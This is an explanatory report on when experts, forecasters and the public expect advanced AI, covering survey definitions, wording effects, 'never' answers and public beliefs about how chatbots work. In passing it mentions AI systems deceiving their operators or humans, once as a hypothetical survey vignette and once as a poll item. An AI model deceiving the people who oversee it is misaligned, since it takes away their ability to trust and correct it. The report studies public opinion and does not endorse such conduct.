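# What the public believes about when advanced AI will arrive, and whether explanations change it

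## What is an AI timeline, and how are beliefs about it measured?

An AI timeline is a belief about when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. A person can give one as a date ("around 2040") or as a set of probabilities ("one chance in four by 2035, even odds by 2050"). Researchers have collected timelines from AI specialists since at least 2009. Forecasting platforms now collect them from volunteers, and pollsters collect them from the general public.

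Timelines affect practical choices. Someone who expects machines to do most office work within ten years has a reason to train for a different job, and a legislature that expects the same has less time to write rules than one that expects it in sixty years. Some researchers also run experiments to test whether a short text or video about AI changes people's answers. Only a few of these experiments ask for a date. Most ask about worry, the risk of catastrophe, support for regulation or how the technology works, and people may change those answers without changing the date they expect.

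### What has to happen by the date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of an industrial revolution, though some researchers use the term for AI able to replace most workers. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely used series of time horizons.

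The success rate is easy to overlook but makes a large difference. In May 2026, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the model's horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) gives it as at least 16 hours at 50% success, but warns that METR's tasks cannot measure reliably beyond that length. AI can therefore already complete eight-hour software tasks on the 50% measure, while on the 80% measure the institute's median expert expected this by 2030 and its median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) by 2028.

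The term "AGI" is even looser. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a harder test. It requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the institute's publication words it differently, as a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

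The best evidence on how far wording can move a forecast date comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates should be close together.

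Grace and colleagues do not know what produces the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also point out that the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and a job the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated. After thinking about a job that is hard to automate, people may well give a later date for all occupations.

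Specialists also misread these milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the questionnaire's instruction to respondents was "Think feasibility, not adoption." Adoption can lag capability by years. *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Anyone asked "when will AI replace workers?" therefore has to guess whether the interviewer means capability or adoption.

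### A year, a probability, or "never"

An interviewer can fix the year and ask for a probability ("How likely is this by 2050?") or fix the probability and ask for a year ("By when will the chance be 50%?"). A person with settled views should give consistent answers to both, since each answer is a point on the same curve of probability over time. But when Grace and colleagues assigned the two forms at random, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The data don't show which form is closer to what people believe, and the published estimate of 2047 combines the two.

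Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To turn these answers into a headline date, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year at which the average crossed 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging rest on judgement calls. Gamma distributions spread all of the probability over finite dates, so they assign no probability to a milestone never being reached. Averaging can let a single confident respondent make the group's forecast much earlier. If three people put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40%, while the median is 20%.

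"Never" is harder to handle when people answer with a number of years. If ten people are asked when they expect AGI, seven might answer 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 50 years, and three might say it will never happen. The median is 5 years if the pollster drops the three "never" answers. If the pollster keeps them and ranks them after every finite date, the median is 15 years, midway between the fifth answer (10) and the sixth (20). Keeping them also lowers the share who expect AGI within ten years, from five in seven to five in ten.

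The mean is a worse summary than the median here. The mean of the seven dates is about 13.6 years, but if the person who said 50 had said 500, it would rise to about 78 while the median stayed at 5. If "never" answers are included, the mean is undefined. If more than half of a sample says "never", there is no median date either, and the only finding is that most people do not expect the event.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a poll that asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, a quarter chose "never" and another 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years". Surveys now also need an option for people who think advanced AI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers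 polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said AGI already exists, while only 3.9% called it unachievable. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is small, so the results are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

One way round the problem is to ask in two steps: how likely is the event at all, and if it happens, when? The Forecasting Research Institute does this. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, on the demanding definition above, would exist before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if so. People often shorten that to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which is not quite what the panel said. With an 80% chance overall, the unconditional probability reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 62.5%. The panel's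 conditional figures were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the even-odds date comes out somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.)

The institute asks panelists to forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so their answers are partly guesses about their colleagues. The institute had trouble with a similar wording before. It had reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it amended the report after a reader's criticism, according to an update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The amended report says that the average expert estimated that 23% of panelists would pick that scenario as the closest match.

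### Where informed forecasts stand

For its newest survey, AI Impacts questioned 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*; dates from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). Two other forecasts circulate widely. One comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. Its July 2026 list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows the community's current medians. The other comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead give the group's forecast dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

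| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors, April 2026 | An "automated coder": AI that can take over all the coding work of a leading AI project | About 2028 to 2030 |
| Metaculus community, July 2026 | "First general AI system": one system that passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car from instructions, and scores highly on knowledge and programming tests | 2032 |
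| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals across non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
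| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Definitions explain part of this spread. An AI that writes all the code at one company is a much smaller advance than a machine that can do every job. But some easier milestones have later dates than harder ones. The institute's AGI leaves out physical work and may cost five times as much as a person, yet its experts expect it eight years later than the conference authors expect machines that do every task more cheaply than people. The Metaculus question includes a robotics test and still has one of the earliest dates. Sarma and colleagues also say that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely even when they share a definition.

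Survey results also depend on who is asked. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its latest survey, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts researchers think the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences that supplied the addresses. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of those companies, put AGI one to four years away. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom had the opposite problem. Of its 170 respondents, 72 came from a conference devoted to AGI, and people who study AGI for a living may be inclined to expect it early.

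The forecasts have also moved, mostly to earlier dates. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which high-level machine intelligence was given an even chance of arriving stayed at about 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Sarma and colleagues consider it meaningful that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have moved in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence for any particular year. The thirteen-year drop in the survey median took only fourteen months, which shows that the earlier figure deserved little weight, and the later figure came from the same kind of questionnaire. There is also no record yet of AGI forecasts that came due, so the methods can't be compared on past accuracy.

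### What an accurate explanation can contain

This spread limits what an experimenter can tell people. Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so an explanation cannot give the true date. It can be right or wrong about how a system works, such as whether a chatbot looks up stored answers or generates text from patterns it learned in training. It can also be right or wrong about what a system has done, if it names the test and the success rate. And it can correctly report what a particular group forecast, when the group made the forecast, and which definition it used.

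"Experts say AGI will arrive in 2050" is not a fair summary of expert forecasts, even though each part has a source. It presents one panel as the whole profession, leaves out that panel's one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century, and omits a definition of AGI stricter than most readers would guess. A fair summary would say that a panel of experts in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance of AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it arrives. It would add that other informed groups expect similar milestones in the early 2030s or the 2040s. In *FAQ*, a post on the AI Impacts survey's methods, Grace says the surveyed researchers' answers should count as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

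The same limit applies to scoring the participants. If someone expects AGI in 2090, reads about the panel and then says 2050, they have moved towards the panel, but researchers may not know for decades whether the new answer is more accurate. Researchers can fairly mark people right or wrong on what the panel forecast or what a current model can do, but for the arrival date itself they can only report how people's answers changed.

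### How to tell whether an explanation changed a view

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read or see different things, then ask everyone the same questions. A short text used this way is called a vignette. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read about AI already differ from people who don't, in interest and probably in expectations. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and those differences shrink as the groups get larger. Researchers can then attribute a difference in the answers to the text.

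The survey of AI authors contains an experiment of this kind, although it tested the questionnaire itself. Half the sample was randomly assigned to each question form, so the 17-year gap between their answers is due to wording alone. A paragraph of explanation may not move timelines that far. A study that asked people for a probability before they read the text and a date afterward could record a shift of that size even if the text had no effect.

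Before-and-after designs ask the same people the same question twice. They show who changed their answer and by how much, but without a control group they cannot show why. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New models, news coverage or second thoughts could each have caused these increases, and the study had no comparison group. A small panel's answers also shift by chance. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on a 2019 survey, found that researchers who had also taken part in the 2016 round moved their even-odds date from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

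A control group lets researchers separate the effect of the text from the effect of everything else that happens between the two questions. Suppose the median forecast among readers of a vignette on recent AI progress moves from 2055 to 2045, while the median in a control group that reads an unrelated text of the same length moves from 2055 to 2050. Being asked again then accounts for five years of the ten-year shift, and the vignette accounts for the other five.

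Giving the control group an unrelated text does not remove demand effects, which are changes in answers that arise because participants guess what the researchers want. Only the participants who read about rapid AI progress, rather than a topic such as canals, can tell which answer would please the researchers. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the control group a text about AI that has no bearing on dates, by hiding the purpose of the study, or by asking only once, after the text, so that nobody has an earlier answer to revise. Asking again some weeks later also helps, because answers given out of politeness are less likely to last.

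What a positive result means depends on which outcome a study measures, because worry and expected dates can move separately, as they have among AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2023, the surveyed conference authors moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence thirteen years earlier, according to Grace and colleagues. Over the same period, their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%. A year later, the forecast date had moved by only five more years, but the median answer to a direct question about extinction or similarly severe loss of human power had doubled from 5% to 10%. Similarly, a vignette about an AI system that deceives its operators could frighten readers without giving them any reason to expect AGI sooner, and one about steady progress on software tasks could lead them to expect it sooner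 without making them more afraid.

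## When does the public expect advanced AI to arrive?

Surveys of the general public have produced very different answers. Among Americans who gave a number in a 2023 survey, the median guess was that AGI would arrive in two years. A year later, 72% of respondents in a Swedish survey said that AI would never do all types of jobs as well as humans. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers asked and which answers they counted.

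Few researchers have asked the public when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Pollsters more often ask whether AI will be good or bad for the country. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, asked Americans in June and July 2026 what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. People can answer that question without having a view on when AGI will arrive.

### Two American surveys, five years apart

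In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, published the survey in 2019, with the forecasts in *High-level machine intelligence*. Respondents read that high-level machine intelligence would exist once machines could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median person. Their median estimates of the probability of this happening were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

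Zhang and Dafoe also combined the public's answers using the curve-fitting method that AI Impacts uses for researchers. The combined forecast gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016. Although 2026 is nearly over, this doesn't show which group was right, because specialists still disagree about whether AGI exists and a single 50% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

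The researchers in that comparison were forecasting a stricter milestone, machines that are better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this could explain a 35-year gap. The gap seemed too large to them, and they had also gotten early dates (a median probability of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037) in a pilot survey that they describe as using the researchers' definition. They ran the pilot in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Neither reason is very strong. AI researchers have since given dates 69 years apart for "every task" and "every occupation", so a change of definition can easily move a forecast by 35 years. And the pilot's respondents read about systems that "operate with the intelligence of an average human being", a much lower standard than the researchers' definition.

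A comparison within the 2018 sample is more informative, because everyone in it read the same definition. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave medians of 50% by 2028 and 70% by 2038, almost the same as everyone else. Only for 2068 did they differ much, with 73% against 88%. Technical education went with more doubt about the long run, then, but it hardly changed the early forecasts. (Most engineers don't do AI research, so this says little about specialists.)

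It is also unclear how much thought respondents gave their answers. People with no idea may answer "about fifty-fifty", and the middle half of the answers for 2028 ranged from 30% to 70%. If many respondents guessed this way, the even-odds date would fall near the first year they were asked about, whichever year that was.

In 2023 the expected dates were earlier still. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted from May to July, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They answered three questions of the form "If you had to guess, how many years from now" will the first AGI, human-level AI or artificial superintelligence be created. The Sentience Institute, the research group that runs the survey series, reports medians of 2 years for AGI and 5 years for each of the others, which means AGI in 2025 and both human-level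 AI and superintelligence in 2028.

Pauketat and colleagues left all three terms undefined to see how people would respond to the words alone. Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, which suggests that many did not use the words as specialists do. Specialists usually take AGI to be at least human-level already, so it can't arrive first. The Sentience Institute takes the order at face value and concludes that people expect AI to become general first and to match humans soon afterwards. But people who had never met the term may have taken "general" AI to mean something like an improved chatbot, in which case the two-year forecast was for something less than AGI.

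The medians also exclude everyone who said the event would never happen, which can only make the medians earlier. The people excluded may differ across the three questions, so the medians of 2 and 5 years may not describe the same group.

Earlier questions could also have affected the dates people gave. Respondents had first answered questions about AI's risks, safety measures and current systems such as GPT-4, including whether they agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Even a few minutes of thinking about powerful AI might make it feel close. The survey had no second group that answered the date questions first, so nobody can tell whether this happened.

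The Sentience Institute compared the result with forecasts on Metaculus. In December 2023, the Metaculus community expected AGI in August 2032, more than eight years away, compared with the public's two. But it expected a weaker form of general AI in 2026, close to the public's date. Whether Americans expected AI much sooner than the forecasters did therefore depends on which kind of AI they had in mind.

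### Sweden: most people say "never"

In *When Will AI Transform Society*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) included people who said a development would never happen. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden, and 1,026 replied, online or on paper, between June and October 2024. For each of six developments, respondents first chose whether AI "will lead to" or "will not lead to" it. Only those who chose "will lead to" then picked a period, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years". The questionnaire had no "don't know" option.

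The table adds up the published percentages to show what share of people expected each development by a given point. Each share is out of everyone who gave a date or said it would not happen.

| AI will lead to | Within 5 years | Within 10 | Within 15 | Within 20 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 22.1% | 57.3% | 72.5% | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 9.0% | 27.8% | 35.7% | 38.8% | 40.9% |
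| Major improvement in living standards | 6.5% | 20.2% | 32.0% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 12.9% | 27.8% | 34.7% | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 3.1% | 9.5% | 17.1% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 4.8% | 13.1% | 19.8% | 22.9% | 28.4% |

Fors Connolly and colleagues use the jobs question as their measure of AGI. Most respondents said it would never happen, and among those who expected it, the most common choice was 6 to 10 years. The abstract says that respondents projected it "beyond 20 years", which doesn't describe these answers well.

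More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that can do every job. These answers seem inconsistent, because a machine that far surpasses people in nearly every field should be able to do their jobs, or at least design robots that could. If respondents understood the questions this way, everyone who expected superintelligence should also have expected machines that can do every job, but at least one in twenty of them did not.

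Both answers can be consistent if people read the questions differently. "All types of jobs" includes nurses, priests and footballers, and some people may think a human has to do such work, however capable the machine is. Superintelligence out of control may instead bring to mind software that nobody can switch off, which wouldn't need to do physical work or comfort patients.

The dates respondents chose suggest another explanation for the reversal. Up to 15 years ahead, more people predicted machines that do all jobs than predicted superintelligence, as expected. The reversal comes almost entirely from those who chose "more than 20 years", who were 10.8% of respondents for superintelligence and 5.4% for jobs. Some of them may have meant little more than "I can't rule it out". Unsure respondents had to answer "will" or "will not", and they may have leaned towards "will" for a frightening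 scenario and "will not" for a duller one.

The way people's answers clustered fits this idea. Fors Connolly and colleagues applied latent class analysis, which groups respondents with similar patterns of answers, to every question except the one about jobs. The largest group, which they called optimists, made up 46.7% of respondents. Nearly all optimists expected medical breakthroughs, 60% expected better living standards, and only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. In the group they called ambivalent (42.2%), four in five expected medical breakthroughs, but about 70% also expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy, and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11.2% were sceptics, who expected little of any kind from AI, and none of them expected better living standards.

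On these figures, roughly four-fifths of the people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence belonged to the ambivalent group. They tended to expect the other bad outcomes too. The superintelligence question therefore probably measured pessimism about AI as much as beliefs about what machines will be able to do, so 33.9% should not count as a forecast of capability alone.

How much people said they knew about AI had little relationship to when they expected advanced AI to arrive. Among people who expected superintelligence, those who rated their knowledge more highly gave slightly later dates, with a rank correlation of 0.14 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For machines that can do all jobs, the correlation was 0.02. Fors Connolly and colleagues tested 24 relationships between a personal characteristic and an expected date, and at their 5% threshold about one would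 appear significant by chance even if none were real. The superintelligence result is therefore weak evidence that better-informed people expect later dates.

Self-rated knowledge was more closely related to whether people expected much from AI. The odds of being an optimist rather than a sceptic were 2.78 times as high for people who claimed good knowledge, and 2.56 times as high for those with some education beyond secondary school. But education was not significantly related to any of the dates. Older people expected superintelligence somewhat sooner than younger people did. This correlation, 0.19, was the strongest between any personal characteristic and a date.

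### A newer American poll with definitions

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) polled 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 about when two milestones would arrive. It described "expert-level AI" to respondents as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a scientific project from start to finish, and "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents could say that the milestone already exists, choose one of five periods, or answer "never" or "not sure". Strong majorities expected both milestones, and few people answered "never". Respondents disagreed about when the milestones would arrive, but they expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI.

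Respondents read a description of superhuman AI which said that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few respondents thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. The statement was evidently not enough to persuade most people, but the poll had no comparison group, so its results can't show whether the statement changed anyone's mind.

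On a separate question about how development will go, 75% expected people to build expert-level AI, and 15% thought technical limits or governments would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. Bryson Gillette, the polling firm, also scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can do now or will be able to do. Among the highest scorers, 86% expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of the lowest. But respondents earned points for recognising what AI can already do, including deceiving humans, so those who think highly of AI's abilities had an advantage. Respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less likely to expect expert-level AI (71%) than those who claimed only a working knowledge (78%).

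The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) presents the poll as a mandate for strong oversight. The institute has an interest in the topic, since it led a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. That doesn't make the answers wrong, but respondents had read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI before they said whether it would ever exist, which gave them a fairly good reason not to answer "never".

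### Putting the same question to the public and to specialists

The surveys so far compare the public with specialists who answered different questions in different years. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem with a panel, launched in June 2025, that gives the same questions to members of the public, AI experts and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The superforecasters had proved their accuracy mainly on geopolitical questions, and they may not be as accurate on AI.

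Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups about METR's time horizon at 80% success, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were close, at 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. The groups differed more on when the horizon would reach 8 hours, with a median of 2037 for the public, 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters.

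Together, the public's two answers imply that progress will slow abruptly. Going from 1.5 to 3 hours by the end of 2026 is one doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 to 8 hours is just under one and a half doublings, and the public allowed ten years or more for it, or about seven years per doubling. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, to about three years per doubling. These rates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, but the public's rate is too slow for that imprecision to explain the slowdown. Members of the public may expect progress to hit a barrier, or they may have treated "8 hours" as a much harder goal and picked a distant year.

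Three days before the survey closed, METR put the Mythos preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year, more than seven months away. The difference was only minutes, however, and the experts' median was only 24 minutes higher than the public's. One near-term question isn't enough to tell whether the public's longer forecasts are worse than the experts'.

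The public also changed its view of AI's importance less than experts and superforecasters did. On the institute's ten-level scale of AI's impact by 2040, the public's mean rose by 0.07 points in nine months, from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' mean rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64 points.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that a slight majority of American adults thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. The results suggest that people can be surprised by the pace of AI without raising their forecasts much, although the two samples are different and impact by 2040 is not the same as an arrival date.

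In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). This is a different kind of milestone because it doesn't measure ability, and an AGI might not have it. Researchers who build AI are also not necessarily experts on consciousness. But both groups read the same definition in the same month, so wording and timing can't explain a difference between their answers.

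The public and the researchers did not differ significantly on dates. When asked for the year by which the chance of advanced AI arriving would reach 50%, both groups gave a median of 2050. When asked for probabilities by fixed years, the public gave medians of 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100, while the researchers gave 25% and 70%. The public's 30% for ten years ahead is also some evidence against the idea that people without expertise always answer "fifty-fifty" for the nearest date.

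The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, compared with 10% for the median researcher. This conflicts with other answers from the public. Among people who named years, the median year by which they gave AI a 90% chance of having subjective experience was 2075, but anyone who gives "never" a 25% chance can't give a 90% chance by any year. The form that asked for years had no "never" option, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made its dates too early.

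### Why the surveys disagree

The table lists the public's answers next to the closest specialist forecasts. It includes Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, whose non-experts were readers of a news article about AI. The Center for the Governance of AI reports the study's medians.

| Public sample | Milestone | Public's answer | Specialists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
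| Readers of a news article (Walsh) | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2039 | 50% by 2061 |
| US, 2018 (Center for the Governance of AI) | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median person | 50% by 2026 | 50% by 2061, on a stricter definition |
| US, 2023 (Sentience Institute) | AGI, undefined | 2025, without "never" answers | Metaculus: 2026 for a weak form, 2032 for a stronger one |
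| Sweden, 2024 (Fors Connolly and colleagues) | All types of jobs, as well as humans | 71.6% "never" | 50% by 2116 for all occupations, in 2023 |
| US, 2024 (Dreksler and colleagues) | Subjective experience | 50% by 2050 | 50% by 2050 |
| Public panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 8-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2037 | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028 |

Including or excluding "never" answers can reverse the result. When they are included, the Swedish sample has no median date, and the public looks more doubtful than the researchers, who gave such machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2116. When they are excluded, as in the 2023 American survey, the median Swedish answer falls between 2035 and 2039, and the public appears to expect such machines more than 75 years before the researchers do. Excluding them arguably makes the two groups more comparable, since the researchers'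 combined date also leaves out the possibility of "never", but the resulting median describes only 28.4% of the Swedish sample.

Differences in definition shift the dates in the same direction. The earliest public dates come from the survey that gave no definition and the one that asked about machines better than the median person. The Swedish survey asked about "all types of jobs". Fors Connolly and colleagues note that this resembles the question about occupations to which AI researchers gave such late dates, and they think the wording may have made their respondents more sceptical.

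The question's layout probably matters as well. Swedes first had to decide whether each development would happen, and only then saw dates. Americans in the 2025 poll read a text that named companies working on the technology, then chose from eight options, one of which was "never". Either feature of the American poll could have made "never" a less common answer. The two surveys also asked about different milestones, in different countries and years. Sweden is the only country covered here besides the United States, so we can't tell whether Swedes are more doubtful than Americans or just answered a harder question.

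Both samples may include too many people interested in AI. Walsh's readers had chosen to read about AI, which may partly explain why their forecast was 22 years earlier than the experts'. In Sweden, three-quarters of the people invited did not respond, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to take part. If so, the true share of Swedes who say "never" could be higher than 72%, because respondents who said they knew little about AI were more often sceptics.

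The year of the survey affects the comparison because specialists now expect advanced AI sooner. By the December 2024 survey, the year by which AI Impacts' specialists gave even odds of machines doing every task had moved to 2042. That shift alone would have closed more than half of the 35-year gap that Zhang and Dafoe found between specialists and the public. ChatGPT can't have caused the public's early dates in 2018, because it didn't exist yet.

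In three of these studies, the public and experts answered much the same question, and each study got a different result. Walsh's non-experts expected the milestone sooner than the experts did, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference, and the Forecasting Research Institute's public panel gave a later date than its experts. Walsh's milestone was broad and the Institute's was precise, which may explain why their results differed. People can picture a broad milestone as something modest, whereas one defined by the length of a task leaves less room for interpretation. This is a guess based on very few questions, and the studies were years apart. It could be tested by asking one sample of the public about both kinds of milestone, with a "never" option for each.

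## What do people think AI is, and where do their ideas come from?

When a pollster asks about "AI" without defining it, people answer about whatever kind of AI they have in mind. Americans now most often think of a chatbot. Few of them know how a chatbot produces its answers, and people's ratings of their own understanding of AI poorly predict how they do on tests. These ideas could plausibly affect when people expect AGI, but researchers have barely tested whether they do.

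### What comes to mind first

In February 2026, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or large language models, the software behind chatbots. No more than 4% named any other single subject.

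Fewer than one person in 200 named AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Forecasters who follow METR's time horizons therefore pay close attention to a kind of AI that hardly any Americans think of first.

The first thing people associate with AI is limited evidence of what they believe about it. Pew asked for a "type" of AI, which invites people to name a product. Someone who answers "ChatGPT" may still imagine a robot when asked about AI in 2050.

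Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." for their paper *From tools to thieves*. They collected 11,790 usable answers through Prolific, an online survey platform, over twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. Some people compared AI to a library and others to a friend. To score how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is much more natural than "It is a teacher".

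The metaphors' human-likeness rose by 34% over the period, and their warmth (how friendly and well-meaning they made AI seem) rose by 41%. Each month's sample was new, so these figures describe a change in the population and can't show which individuals changed their minds. People may also have started talking about chatbots in a friendlier way without changing what they think the machines can do.

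### How people think a chatbot works

The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025. They weighted the answers to match the population and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Searchlight mostly analyzed attitudes, but it also released the data, which the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) used to report what people know about chatbots.

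| Question | Correct answer | Common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5% |
| How did they learn to write? | By reading huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What happens when you ask one a question? | It guesses which words should come next: 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%; it follows a script of prewritten responses: 21% |
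| What does "hallucination" mean? | The AI makes things up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

The remaining 6% thought that when you ask a question, a person in the background writes the answer. The four options add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "don't know", so some respondents must have guessed. The responses weren't random, because far more people chose the database than the hidden person, but the correct option got only 28%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The 28% is also close to the 24% who knew how language models work in an experiment run in three countries.

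The database answer is wrong but understandable. Many chatbots can search the web, and 86% of the chatbot users in Pew's survey use them to look for information. To the user, this feels like looking something up.

Many people's ideas about chatbots also conflict. Since 51% knew what a hallucination is and only 28% chose the answer about guessing words, at least 23% knew that chatbots make things up but chose another explanation of how they work. A database that returns exact answers wouldn't make any up. These people may never have tried to reconcile the two ideas, or may have picked the database only because the quiz made them choose something.

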